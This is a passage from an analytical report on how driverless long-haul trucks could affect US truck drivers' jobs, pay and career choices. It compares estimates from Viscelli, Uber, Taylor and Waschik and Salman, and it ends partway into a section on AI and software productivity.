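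Taylor and Waschik (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Automation in Long-Haul Trucking Using USAGE-Hwy*, start from the bureau's 2018 figure of 1,852,450 for heavy and tractor-trailer drivers alone. About 896,000 of them worked for trucking companies, and they assume that the rest drove for the in-house fleets of shops, factories and other businesses. Using survey data compiled by Gittleman and Monaco, they estimate that 52 percent of trucks at trucking companies and 8 percent of in-house fleet trucks mainly make trips of more than 200 miles. That gives about 539,000 long-haul drivers, or 29 percent of heavy-truck drivers.

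The survey dates from 2002, so the shares may have changed. The bureau's count also leaves out the self-employed. The sociologist Steve Viscelli (2018), in *Driverless?*, cites a 2010 survey of long-haul drivers at truck stops, in which 35 percent were owner-operators.

Other counts are lower. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) puts the total at 3.3 million truck drivers, about 400,000 of them long-haul. Torc develops driverless trucks, so it benefits from a low count, but Gittleman and Monaco's upper limit for the jobs at risk is also about 400,000. By any of these counts, fewer than one in five of the 3 million truckers does the work that driverless trucks would take over first.

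### Work other than driving

Imas and a co-author describe a long-haul driver who does little but drive, while Gittleman and Monaco describe a more varied job. In *Evaluating the impact of autonomous long-haul trucking deployment in California using USAGE-Hwy*, Waschik (2021) quotes Gittleman and Monaco's list of tasks that may be hard to automate, which includes checking vehicles, inspecting loads, maintaining logs and securing cargo.

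People in the industry also point out that truckers do more than drive. Route Fifty's *Could Self-Driving Trucks Be Good for Truckers?* (2018) describes how Alden Woodrow, who led Uber's self-driving truck product, rode along with a load of tomatoes to a California cannery. He watched drivers move axles, check brakes and air hoses, and talk to people at each stop. Joe Rajkovacz of the Western States Trucking Association, a former driver, added that a driver can make basic repairs when a truck breaks down a hundred miles from anywhere, while a company would have to send a tow truck to a driverless one.

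How much these tasks protect a job depends on the kind of trucking. According to Viscelli, drivers who haul full trailers for large companies rarely load, unload or look after special freight. The same is true of drivers who move trailers between terminals for parcel companies or for carriers that combine small shipments from several customers. Imas's description fits these jobs well. It is much less accurate for drivers who haul heavy machinery or make several local deliveries a day, since they do a lot of work outside the cab.

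A long-haul driver's other tasks may not protect the job from automation, because other people can do many of them. A mechanic can inspect the truck before it leaves, and warehouse staff can secure the load. This makes long-haul driving a fairly weak bundle of tasks. Taylor and Waschik assume that driverless trucks could replace at most 80 percent of long-haul drivers, because people would still accompany high-value goods, hazardous materials and loads that cross a border.

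### Transfer hubs

In the late 2010s, most developers planned to use driverless trucks on highways and human drivers on city streets. Trailers would pass between them at transfer hubs, which are yards near highways. Korosec (2018), in *Uber's Self-Driving Trucks Are Shuttling Customer Loads In Arizona*, describes an early example at Topock, Arizona. Uber's self-driving trucks, which still had safety drivers on board, brought consumer goods there along Interstate 40. They swapped trailers with human-driven trucks from Southern California, and each truck then went back the way it came.

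With no safety driver, a load would need two local drivers. One would take the trailer from a warehouse to the nearest hub, where a worker or the driver would unhook it, check it and couple it to a driverless tractor. The tractor would haul it to a hub outside the destination city, and the second driver would take it to the customer. Either driver might also pick up a trailer going the other way.

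The swap takes time and money, so it pays only on longer trips. A driver's pay and benefits cost about $1.03 a mile in 2025, so taking the driver off 450 highway miles saves about $460, while taking the driver off 100 miles saves about $100. If the two handovers add $150 to the cost of a load, only the longer trip saves enough to cover them. Uber's freight business reasons the same way and estimates the market for the hub model at 25 billion miles of long-distance freight in standard enclosed trailers, according to Food Logistics' *Uber Freight Survey Highlights Future of Autonomous Trucking*. If that is a year's traffic and a long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, it is the work of about 250,000 drivers.

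Viscelli also considers arrangements with very different effects on jobs. If the driver slept on board while the truck drove itself, every truck would still have a driver, but each driver could move more freight. If one person led a convoy of driverless trucks, some long-haul jobs would survive, and he thinks they would be good ones. The largest losses would come from driverless trucks that went all the way from one warehouse to another. Many warehouses are within a few miles of an interstate, on roads built for trucks, with few pedestrians or complicated intersections. Viscelli expected hubs to come first and direct trips to follow in a limited number of places, so some of the local jobs that hubs would create may not last.

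### Four ways to estimate the effect on drivers

Estimates of how driverless trucks would affect drivers differ partly because they measure different things. Their sponsors also had different interests. The labor research center at the University of California, Berkeley, and Working Partnerships USA, a workers' advocacy group, commissioned Viscelli's report. Uber had bought the self-driving truck company Otto for $680 million in 2016, according to Transport Topics' *How Autonomous Trucks Could Lead to More Driving Jobs, Not Fewer*. Taylor worked at a research center of the US Department of Transportation, which sponsored an earlier version of the model she and Waschik used.

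| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Viscelli | Large carriers' revenue divided by revenue per driver | 294,000 long-distance jobs at risk |
| Federal shipment records for 2017 | Drivers' hours on loads that go more than 150 miles, split into highway and city | 10 percent of those hours affected if driverless trucks run only in the South, 94 percent if they run everywhere |
| Uber | Simulation with 1 million driverless trucks | About 1 million jobs move from long-haul to local driving, and about 400,000 more appear |
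| Taylor and Waschik | Model of the whole economy up to 2050 | 17 to 20 percent fewer jobs at trucking companies, with layoffs of long-haul drivers only if adoption is fast |

Viscelli had no direct count of drivers in each kind of trucking, so he estimated most of the numbers from revenue. The 86 largest carriers of full trailers of ordinary goods earned about $30.5 billion from that business. Companies that did little else took in about $174,000 per driver, which implies around 175,000 drivers. The same method gives 36,000 drivers of refrigerated trailers and 127,000 at carriers that combine small shipments. He assumed that 40 percent of the latter, or 51,000, drive between terminals. He added 32,000 drivers at parcel companies, estimated from the number of tractors, for a total of 294,000.

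This method counts jobs at the companies most likely to buy driverless trucks. It leaves out drivers at smaller carriers, which would have to compete with those trucks on price. Viscelli expects these carriers to cut wages, and some to go out of business or sell to larger ones. Driverless trucks would therefore affect more than 294,000 drivers.

The shipment records come from the Commodity Flow Survey, a federal sample of 5.9 million shipments. The survey gives the origin and destination of each load, which makes it possible to estimate how much of each trip is on the highway. The share of drivers' hours affected ranges from 10 to 94 percent, depending on where the trucks can operate. If they could run anywhere in the country but only in spring and summer, more than half of the hours would be affected.

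The 94 percent figure exaggerates the highway's share of the work because it includes the ten-hour rests that drivers have to take on long trips and leaves out the time they spend loading and waiting. In Viscelli's description of a typical 500-mile load, the highway part takes about nine hours. Delivering the load, waiting, and picking up the next one takes another six to eight hours, so the ends of the trip take up 40 to 47 percent of the driver's working time. On a 1,000-mile load, they would take up 24 to 30 percent. Most of the work at the ends would still need a person under the hub model.

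### Uber's simulation

Uber forecasts more jobs because cheaper long-distance freight would create more local driving. According to Supply Chain Digest's *Supply Chain Graphic of the Week* (2018), Uber found that with 1 million driverless trucks, close to 1 million jobs would shift from long-haul to local driving, and higher demand would add about 400,000. The 1.4 million local jobs in the earlier account of this simulation therefore include about 1 million that replace long-haul jobs, and the net gain is about 400,000.

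That result depends on a very large increase in freight. Uber assumed that a driverless truck could do about twice the work of a human-driven one, so a million of them would do the work of 2 million of today's trucks. Taylor and Waschik estimate that the country had about 582,000 long-haul tractor-trailers in 2018. Long-distance trucking would have to more than triple to keep Uber's fleet busy, unless the fleet also took over many shorter trips. An elasticity of about 0.5 best fits the evidence on freight, and at that level even a 40 percent fall in the price of trucking would raise traffic by less than a third.

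The number of long-haul jobs is also hard to reconcile with other counts. Uber moves nearly twice as many people out of long-haul driving as Taylor and Waschik think were doing it in 2018. Some of the difference may be growth, since Uber's forecast without any driverless trucks already added 766,000 trucking jobs over ten years, according to FreightWaves' *Now that Uber Freight has launched, what does this mean for truckers?*

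Uber presented the million trucks as a scenario, not a prediction. Woodrow told the reporter that the company deliberately chose very aggressive numbers, with 25, 50 or 70 percent of today's trucks driving themselves, to see how the labor market would react. Jobs rose in all the scenarios. Land Line's *An Uber Fairy Tale* objects that Uber's announcement described only one of nine scenarios, and it rejects the idea that removing long-haul drivers could create driving jobs. Land Line is the magazine of an association of owner-operators, who have their own reasons to dislike Uber's conclusion. The second objection goes too far, because loads that pass through hubs need local drivers.

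Charles Hodgson, an economist who consulted for the driverless-truck company Ike, produced a second company-linked simulation. He used state data from 2000 to 2016 to estimate how many more drivers employers hire when drivers' wages fall, separately for long-haul and short-haul driving. He then combined these estimates with projected retirements to forecast employment up to 2030. Ike argued that automation would add driving jobs. Measuring how employers respond is better than assuming it, but wages differ little between states, and such small differences are weak evidence of what happens when employers no longer pay a driver for the highway part of a trip.

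### Slow, medium and fast adoption

Taylor and Waschik ask what would happen to drivers over 30 years, including how many would lose their jobs rather than leave them. Their model covers the whole economy, so cheaper trucking affects the prices of other goods, what households buy, and how many workers other industries can hire. They assume that trucking companies start adopting driverless trucks in 2021. That didn't happen on the scale they modeled, so the pattern of their results matters more than the dates.

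After ten years, about 30 percent of companies have begun to adopt driverless trucks in the slow case, 60 percent in the medium case and 95 percent in the fast case. A company that has begun replaces a ninth of its long-haul fleet each year, because the trucks last about nine years. Equipping each truck to drive itself costs $100,000 at first and $50,000 later. The company saves on drivers, uses about 5 percent less fuel, and gets more work out of each truck because the truck doesn't have to stop for a driver to rest.

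In the model, trucking companies move about 8 percent more freight by 2050 than they otherwise would, while railroads carry about 10 percent less. Savings on labor and trucks equal roughly 8 percent of trucking companies' costs, so the model implies a demand elasticity of about one. That is at the top of the likely range, but employment at trucking companies falls by 17 to 20 percent. In-house fleets, which make few long trips, lose 4 to 5 percent of their jobs.

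Layoffs are much rarer than these losses suggest. Taylor and Waschik calculate how many long-haul drivers companies hire each year as

hiring = change in the number of drivers + 10.5 percent of last year's drivers

where 10.5 percent is the share who leave the occupation in a normal year. Companies lay people off only if the number of drivers has to fall faster than that. In the slow and medium cases it never does. In the fast case it does for five years, starting in 2032, and layoffs reach almost 10,000 a year, or about 1.4 percent of the long-haul drivers there would have been without automation. FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks* reports nearly the same result from the earlier version, at most 11,000 layoffs a year.

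Most of the jobs can disappear even if there are few layoffs. If 10.5 percent of drivers leave every year and nobody replaces them, two thirds of the jobs disappear in ten years without any layoffs. In the model, companies hire more than 110,000 long-haul drivers in 2050 without automation and about 20,000 with it, so the loss falls on people who would have become long-haul drivers.

The forecast of few layoffs also assumes that drivers keep leaving at the normal rate and that they leave in the places where driverless trucks arrive. If the trucks first take over routes in Texas, a retirement in Ohio doesn't help a Texas driver. Taylor and Waschik argue that displaced long-haul drivers could take short-haul jobs, because about 138,000 short-haul drivers leave their jobs each year, far more than the number of long-haul drivers who would be laid off. They probably could, but the model doesn't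 include the pay they would accept or how far they would have to move.

### One hundred drivers

The result depends on how many drivers are long-haul. Suppose a country has 100 truck drivers, 25 of them long-haul, which is close to Taylor and Waschik's estimate of 29 percent. Driverless trucks replace all 25, and the price of trucking falls by 25 percent. If freight then grows by 11 percent, as in Huang and Kockelman's simulation, the number of local drivers rises from 75 to about 83.

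Freight has to grow by a third to employ 100 drivers again. That takes an elasticity of about one, because customers who keep spending the same amount can buy a third more freight when the price falls by a quarter. (Dividing the 33 percent growth in freight by the 25 percent fall in price, the method that gave 0.4 for the 11 percent increase, gives 1.3.) If 60 of the 100 drivers are long-haul, which is closer to the mix at trucking companies, freight has to grow much more.

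| | 25 long-haul drivers | 60 long-haul drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers left if freight doesn't grow | 75 | 40 |
| Drivers left if freight grows by 11 percent | 83 | 44 |
| Freight growth needed to employ 100 drivers | 33% | 150% |
| Elasticity that would produce it | 1.0 | 3.2 |

The example's biggest omission is the local work at the ends of long trips. If long-haul drivers spent 40 percent of their working time collecting and delivering loads, as on Viscelli's 500-mile trip, local drivers would take over that work. The first country would then keep 85 drivers, or 94 if freight grew 11 percent. The second would keep 64, or 71 with the same growth. On these figures, hubs preserve more jobs than the extra freight does. If trucks later drove straight from warehouse to warehouse, the local jobs would go too.

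The example also looks too favorable because local work depends on the number of loads, while the 11 percent figure measures ton-miles. A factory that buys steel from 600 miles away instead of 300 doubles the ton-miles without adding a local trip. Freight that moves from rail to driverless trucks may not add local trips either, since containers that travel by train usually already start and finish their journey on a truck.

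The assumed 25 percent price cut is also generous if driverless trucks replace only a quarter of drivers. If drivers' pay is 44 percent of the cost of trucking, replacing 25 of every 100 drivers saves about 11 percent of that cost. The rest of the cut would have to come from running the trucks more hours a day and burning less fuel. If the price fell by only 11 percent, demand would need an elasticity of about 2.5 to bring the number of drivers back to 100, close to the break-even figure of 2.3 for drivers.

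Freight also grows for reasons unrelated to automation. Torc cites a forecast that trucks will carry 13.99 billion tons in 2035, 24 percent more than the 11.27 billion they carried in 2024. That growth would raise the 75 local drivers to 93 in about a decade, and many people would see an occupation that had barely shrunk. Without driverless trucks, the same growth would have raised the number of drivers to 124.

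### Pay and location of the local jobs

Even if new local driving jobs replaced every lost long-haul job, they might be worse jobs. Viscelli collected the average yearly pay for several kinds of driving, mostly from surveys between 2014 and 2017.

| Kind of driving | Average yearly pay |
|---|---|
| Long-haul, full trailers | $46,641 to $53,690 |
| Long-haul, combined small shipments | $69,208 |
| Long-haul, parcel companies | $59,660 |
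| Local delivery in light trucks | $35,610 |
| Short trips from seaports, employees | $35,000 |
| Short trips from seaports, independent contractors | $28,783 |

The pay gap is smaller for some local jobs than the table suggests. Local drivers at carriers that combine small shipments earned around $60,000 a year, about $9,600 less than their long-haul colleagues. The pay of drivers who serve transfer hubs will depend on which of these groups they come to resemble.

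Viscelli expects them to resemble port drivers, who also make short trips to and from a yard where trailers or containers change hands. More than 80 percent of port drivers worked as independent contractors, and he thinks most of those should legally have been employees. They worked 59 hours a week on average, and because companies paid them by the load, they lost money whenever they had to wait. Doug Bloch, a Teamsters union official, agreed that hubs would create jobs but told Route Fifty he expected contractors to fill them, on terms that would undercut unionized employers such as UPS.

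These warnings come from people who want stronger protection for drivers, and neither Viscelli nor Bloch could observe a working network of hubs. The comparison also depends on which long-haul jobs disappear. About 211,000 of the jobs that Viscelli considers at risk are with companies that haul full trailers, and few people stay in them. Yearly turnover at the large companies was 95 percent in 2017. At one that researchers studied, half of more than 5,000 new drivers left within about 27 weeks. A long-haul driver may spend 200 days a year away from home, so some would accept lower pay for a local job that let them sleep at home.

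The other 83,000 jobs, at parcel companies and carriers of small shipments, are among the best in trucking, and many are unionized, so those drivers have the most to lose. They are older than the average worker, and many will have retired before driverless trucks become common.

Location may be a bigger obstacle than pay. Long-haul drivers can live almost anywhere because they are away for weeks at a time, and many live in rural areas where living costs are lower. Hubs would be near cities, ports and factories. Route Fifty predicts that local jobs will grow in places such as Northern California but not northern Idaho. A driver from Idaho could move, but housing near the hub would probably cost more and the job might pay less.

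Displaced drivers would also face competition for the local jobs. More than 10 million Americans hold the license needed to drive a heavy truck, but only about 3 million trucks require one. Viscelli believes that several million of these license holders tried long-haul driving and quit, and that some would return if they could be home every night. Their return would help companies fill the new jobs, but it would also hold down pay and leave fewer openings for displaced long-haul drivers.

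## How fast driverless trucks are arriving and how drivers respond

In Taylor and Waschik's model, companies lay off long-haul drivers only when they cut jobs faster than drivers leave on their own, which is 10.5 percent a year. If the country still has about 539,000 of these drivers, roughly 57,000 leave every year. If a driverless truck does about twice the work of one with a driver, as Uber assumed, companies would have to add more than 28,000 driverless trucks a year before layoffs became unavoidable nationally.

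Only a minority of those departures are retirements. *End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025) gives the ages of 211,147 people who obtained or renewed a Class A license, which tractor-trailer drivers need, in New York State between 2015 and 2023. Their median age was 48, and a quarter were 58 or older. If that quarter retires over the next ten years, about 2.5 percent of drivers would retire each year, or 13,000 long-haul drivers. Many of the others leave for different jobs, which they can do only while other employers are hiring. In a deep recession, departures could fall close to the number of retirements, and about 7,000 new driverless trucks a year would then be enough to cause layoffs.

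Turnover at large long-haul carriers is far higher, 95 percent in 2017, but it includes drivers who move from one carrier to another. Those moves don't shrink the occupation, though they make it easy for a single company to cut its workforce. A carrier with 1,000 drivers and that turnover hires about 950 people a year. If it bought 100 driverless trucks to do the work of 200 drivers, it could hire about 750 that year and dismiss nobody.

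### Aurora and Kodiak

Aurora and Kodiak, two leading American developers, both started on highways in Texas. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025 with nobody on board. It later put an observer behind the wheel at the request of PACCAR, which makes the trucks, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Launches Driverless Runs Between Fort Worth and El Paso* (2025). Observers also rode on the 600-mile El Paso route when it opened six months after the first, though they sat away from the wheel. A spokesperson still called the trucks driverless because the software did all the driving. But the observer is paid for the whole trip, so a truck with one doesn't yet save any labor.

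Heavy Duty Trucking (2026) reported that Aurora has since prepared a route of about 1,000 miles between Fort Worth and Phoenix. Federal rules let a driver spend 11 hours at the wheel before a ten-hour rest. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a driver working alone would need about 27 hours for the trip, and a driverless truck about 17. Carriers can match the driverless time today only by putting two drivers in the cab to take turns.

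Driverless trucks have not driven far yet. Aurora's *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports more than 250,000 driverless miles between April 2025 and January 2026, and Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026) puts the total at 440,000 by June. A long-haul driver covers about 100,000 miles a year, so Aurora's trucks did the work of about four drivers in those 14 months. Aurora reported in January that its system had caused no collisions. That is encouraging, but American trucks cover tens of millions of miles for every death in a truck crash, so a few hundred thousand miles are too few to show whether driverless trucks cause fewer deaths.

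In February 2026, Aurora aimed to finish the year with more than 200 driverless trucks, and it expects to have tens of thousands eventually. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) describes second-generation equipment, fitted to trucks made by International, that would let it operate without the observer. Aurora (2026) announced in July that those trucks were on the road and that it could deploy "hundreds" during the year. Roush, which produces them, was aiming for a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

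The largest known order comes from Hirschbach, an Iowa carrier that plans to acquire 500 Aurora trucks. Truckers News' *Carrier CEO* (2026) reports that the final deal, which the companies had yet to sign in May, would cover 500 million driverless miles, or a million per truck. One human driver would need about 5,000 years to drive all 500 million, so if the trucks ran them over five years, they would do the work of 1,000 drivers. Aurora also announced driverless deliveries in Texas for McLane, a wholesale distributor with its own fleet.

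Kodiak is further behind on highways. In September, Kodiak AI (2026) reaffirmed that it would launch driverless long-haul service by the end of the year. It said its safety case, the documented argument that the trucks are safe enough to run without a person, was 93 percent ready. It chose Interstate 45 between Dallas and Houston for the launch. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026) reports that Kodiak said its trucks were completing the run without the observer taking control. Kodiak's chief executive, Don Burnette, repeated the year-end target on television (Hays, 2026, *Kodiak ready to 'pull the driver' and launch unsupervised driverless trucks*).

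In October Kodiak also began carrying freight for Charger USA between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border (Guthrie, 2026, *Kodiak AI and Charger USA launch autonomous trucking between Dallas and Laredo*). Those trucks almost certainly still had someone on board, because on December 1 the company was still nearing its first driverless highway trips (Fisher, 2026, *Inside Kodiak AI’s push toward driverless long-haul freight*).

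If Aurora reaches its target of 200 trucks, it will have about one for every 2,900 of the 582,000 long-haul tractor-trailers that Taylor and Waschik counted in 2018, and one for every 15,000 of the roughly 3 million trucks that require a commercial license. Even 50,000 driverless trucks, each doing the work of two drivers, would replace about a fifth of long-haul drivers.

### The rules on driverless trucks

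A robotaxi company can start in one city with a willing state government, but a long-haul truck has to cross state lines. Fong (2026), in *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*, gives this as the first reason trucks have lagged behind robotaxis. Arizona and Texas welcomed driverless trucks early. California, the important holdout, opened its roads to testing in April 2026 as a step toward commercial service. Companies can now plan for trips between Fort Worth and the Inland Empire, the warehouse district east of Los Angeles.

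Another obstacle was a safety rule that requires drivers to set out warning triangles behind a truck stopped on the shoulder of a highway, which a driverless truck can't do. The federal Department of Transportation now lets driverless trucks use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. Vince Fong, a California congressman (not the Benjamin Fong who wrote the article), has introduced a bill that would override state laws and set a single national framework. Its text is now part of the Build America 250 Act, a surface transportation bill that was still going through Congress in September.

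Companies could still lose permission to operate, as Waymo did on California's freeways in November, and long-haul trucks do most of their driving on freeways. Liability could slow or speed adoption. The Supreme Court has ruled that people hurt in a crash can sue the broker who booked the truck, and Fong reports that C.H. Robinson, the largest broker, recently lost a $604 million suit. Brokers therefore have a reason to avoid driverless trucks until those trucks build a good safety record, and may then come to prefer them.

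### When departures would no longer be enough

Adding 1,000 driverless trucks a year would replace about 2,000 drivers annually, less than 4 percent of those who leave long-haul driving anyway. But production could grow. In one scenario, companies put 1,000 driverless trucks on the road in 2027 and double the number they add every year, while freight stays the same.

| Year | Driverless trucks added | Drivers they replace | Drivers who leave anyway | New drivers hired | Layoffs |
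|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 56,000 | 48,000 | 0 |
| 2030 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 55,000 | 39,000 | 0 |
| 2031 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 53,000 | 21,000 | 0 |
| 2032 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 14,000 |
| 2033 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 43,000 | 0 | 85,000 |

Companies in this example would still be hiring thousands of drivers each year before they began dismissing any. Someone who looked only at hiring in 2031 would see a slow decline.

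The doubling is an assumption, and past forecasts of driverless trucks have usually been too early. Salman recalls that a 2017 National Academies report forecast that self-driving vehicles would be widespread by now, and Taylor and Waschik projected that trucking companies would start adopting them in 2021. Paxton describes the industry in the early 2020s as a graveyard of failed startups. But slower growth could still cause layoffs if the first 10,000 trucks all ran in Texas and Arizona, where they would do the work of 20,000 drivers on a few highways.

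### Why drivers might leave first

Drivers and people considering the job can follow news of driverless trucks, just as employers can. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2023) models an occupation that will suffer a large, permanent fall in demand at an unknown date. Young people will enter it only if it pays an "obsolescence rent", which is extra pay for the risk. As the date approaches, the workforce shrinks and ages.

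As a simplified example, suppose a comparable job without the risk of automation pays $50,000 a year, and a driver replaced by a machine loses $150,000 in retraining, moving costs and lower pay. If the chance of being replaced is 2 percent a year, the expected loss is $3,000 a year, so newcomers will choose trucking only if it pays at least $53,000. If the chance rises to 10 percent, trucking has to pay at least $65,000.

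Suppose leaving the occupation would cost current drivers the same $150,000. At a 5 percent interest rate, that equals $7,500 a year, so they stay unless driving pays less than about $42,500. At wages between $42,500 and $53,000, nobody enters and drivers leave only to retire, so the workforce shrinks and ages. Employers who want new drivers have to raise pay.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested the idea on teamsters, the workers who drove teams of horses before motor trucks. As widespread use of trucks drew nearer, the number of teamsters fell, while their average age and wages rose. If demand for horse-drawn wagons had simply dropped, wages should have fallen too. Rising wages suggest that workers were leaving the job, or declining to enter it, faster than demand was falling. Some of the rise could reflect age, though, since experienced drivers may have earned more all along. According to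 Salman, the group found similar patterns among dressmakers and milliners in the early twentieth century, but mixed evidence for today's truckers.

### What Salman found among today's drivers

Salman looks for the same response now, before driverless trucks have replaced drivers on a large scale. Almost every driver in the country hears the national news about self-driving trucks, so Salman instead uses Waymo's robotaxis, which reached 136 zip codes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin between 2017 and 2024. People who live among them, or have friends who do, get a much stronger impression that the technology works.

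The study measures that exposure in two ways. In California, Salman compares zip codes where Waymo operated with others in the same county. In New York, which had no robotaxis, he uses Facebook data to estimate the share of each zip code's friendships that are with people in places with robotaxis. That share is the zip code's exposure, and it rises whenever Waymo expands into a place where residents have friends. Comparing zip codes within the same county and year removes most of the effect of local demand for drivers.

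The table below shows the main results. Except in the first row, each figure is the change associated with one standard deviation more exposure through friends.

| Outcome | Where and when | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor-trailer licenses as a share of all driver's licenses | California zip codes with robotaxis, 2012–2025 | Down 0.6 to 1 percentage point (the average share is 2.8 percent) |
| Tractor-trailer licenses as a share of licenses issued | New York, 2015–2023 | Down 0.23 points, or 9 percent |
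| The same, for people aged 42 or younger | New York | Down 0.41 points |
| Licenses for buses and single-unit trucks | New York | No measurable change |
| Truck and delivery drivers as a share of the labor force | United States, 2012–2021 | Down 0.03 points, or 1.2 percent |
| Drivers' weekly hours | United States | Up 12 minutes |
| Drivers' earnings after inflation | United States | Up about 2.6 percent |
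| Share of drivers with a mortgage | United States | Down, but only weakly significant |

The pattern fits the model. Younger people, who have more years of income at stake, responded almost twice as strongly as drivers in general. People with licenses for buses and single-unit trucks, who mostly work locally, didn't respond. Those who kept driving worked slightly longer and earned more, perhaps because they were saving for a job loss or because employers had to pay them more to accept the risk. Drivers who fear for their income might also avoid the fixed payments of a mortgage. Salman suggests that some young people may similarly be choosing other work when their employment falls in occupations exposed to AI.

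The California result is the least convincing. Waymo chose where to operate, and truck drivers may have been leaving those parts of San Francisco and Los Angeles for other reasons, such as rising rents. Salman adjusts for income, education and other differences between zip codes. Still, a fall of 0.6 to 1 percentage point is very large when the average share is 2.8 percent, especially since licenses last for years and drivers who quit usually let them expire.

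New York offers better evidence, because Waymo didn't choose its cities based on where New Yorkers had friends. Licenses fell more sharply after robotaxis expanded in 2021 from the Phoenix suburbs to San Francisco, which has closer ties to New York. Salman also repeated the analysis with similar places that had no robotaxis and found no significant effect. The pandemic may complicate these findings, since it changed the job market shortly before the sharper fall.

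Salman's national figure, a loss of about 180,000 drivers for each standard deviation of exposure, is probably too high. It comes from applying the 9 percent fall in New York licenses to all 2 million heavy-truck drivers. But New York licenses last eight years, so 9 percent fewer licenses in a year doesn't mean 9 percent fewer drivers. The national survey of workers gives a fall of 1.2 percent, or about 24,000 drivers. Salman points out that this survey ends in 2021, soon after robotaxis reached San Francisco, and that it includes delivery drivers, so it may understate the effect on truckers.

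The evidence that fear caused these changes is indirect. In shopping records from 2,365 households, Salman found that those with more exposure through friends spent $2.60 a month more on alcohol and tobacco after 2021, a 15 percent increase. No other occupation group showed a similar rise. Only about half of the workers in Salman's group drove for a living, and the rest had related jobs, mostly in factories. People also drink and smoke more for many reasons, so the result is suggestive at best.

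### Why drivers are scarce in 2026

Drivers' pay has risen recently, and carriers are rejecting more of the loads shippers offer. Fear of automation could explain this, since the model predicts rising pay and fewer drivers. Fong instead attributes the shortage to a government crackdown on commercial licenses issued to foreign nationals and to stricter English proficiency rules for drivers. In that account, fewer drivers and trucks are available, while shippers aren't sending much more freight.

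The timing favors Fong's explanation. Robotaxis have been spreading since 2017, so fear of automation should have raised drivers' pay gradually, but ATRI's survey found that drivers' wages rose more slowly than prices in both 2024 and 2025. Carriers had also cut capacity during a long freight recession, which by itself would make trucks scarce once freight stopped falling. Paxton's more familiar explanation is that the hours are long, the work is hard and qualifying is expensive, but all of that was true when wages were lagging, so it can't explain the change.

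License records could separate these explanations. A crackdown on foreign nationals should reduce licenses for buses and single-unit trucks as well as tractor-trailers, and among drivers of all ages. Fear of driverless trucks should mostly reduce the number of young people applying to drive tractor-trailers. A freight recession should reduce the number of working drivers before it reduces the number of licenses.

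The cause of a driver shortage matters more to drivers than to employers, since any shortage makes drivers more expensive to hire. People who turn down trucking because of the risk of automation have chosen something else, and those who remain earn the obsolescence rent. Drivers who lose their licenses because of a rule change lose their income without compensation, although the remaining drivers may still get higher pay. If the government reversed the policy, many of those who lost their licenses could return, and pay would probably fall back.

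### Whether leaving early protects drivers

Every young person who decides against long-haul driving is one fewer driver for companies to lay off later. In the example where companies double the number of driverless trucks every year, they hire 21,000 new drivers in 2031 and start layoffs in 2032. If those 21,000 people stayed away, or if companies filled the jobs with drivers close to retirement, the 14,000 layoffs in 2032 would be unnecessary. An experienced driver who moves to local work now would get there before displaced drivers and returning license holders compete for the same jobs.

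Salman warns of a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which drivers leave because they expect automation, their departure raises pay, and higher pay gives companies a stronger reason to automate. The effect is probably small for now, because carriers already have a strong financial reason to automate. At $1.03 a mile for a driver's pay and benefits, a truck that covers 200,000 miles a year without a driver saves about $206,000 a year, about twice the $100,000 that Taylor and Waschik assume it costs to equip a truck. A 10 percent raise for drivers would add about $21,000 to the savings, but it wouldn't speed up safety testing, truck production or the bill in Congress.

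Higher driver pay could matter more to the developers than to the carriers. Aurora plans to switch in 2027 to a model in which carriers own the trucks and pay Aurora for the driving. The more human drivers cost, the more Aurora can charge and the more easily it can raise money to expand. Over a decade, a lasting driver shortage could therefore bring driverless trucks sooner, including on routes where they would otherwise not be worth running.

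Leaving trucking early also has a downside if driverless trucks arrive late. Salman cites research showing that people without jobs are the largest group entering trucking, often because they need to replace lost pay. They may not have the option of a safer job at similar pay. Someone who gave up on trucking in 2017 because of robotaxis in Phoenix has so far missed nine years in an occupation where driverless trucks have replaced almost nobody.

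## Whether cheaper white-collar work finds more buyers

Researchers have estimated how freight traffic responds to price. For office work, they have mostly measured how much faster people finish tasks with AI, and much less often measured whether customers then buy more. The best evidence is on software, because programmers and app stores leave detailed records of what people make and what others use.

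### Software: more code, slightly more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are code changes that a programmer submits for approval. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

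Some of that increase happened for everyone at the same time, whether or not they used AI. When He and colleagues compared AI users with coworkers in the same month, AI use accounted for a rise in output to about 1.5 times the earlier level. Heavy users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

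These figures suggest that each pull request became roughly a quarter to a half cheaper. The median American software developer earns about $11,300 a month, or about $535 per pull request at the early-2025 rate. By April 2026 the company was also spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool. Pay and AI together then cost about $275 per pull request, or $394 if AI caused only the smaller increase.

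The company's total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, though it could have kept output the same and employed fewer programmers. Output per developer only doubled, so about one and a half times as many people must have been submitting code, including managers who had written little before. But this was a growing company with no limit on AI spending, and He and colleagues didn't measure whether customers paid anything for the extra code.

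Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measure something closer to what customers receive. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. The tools were of three kinds: those that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that finish assignments alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

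| What developers produced | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
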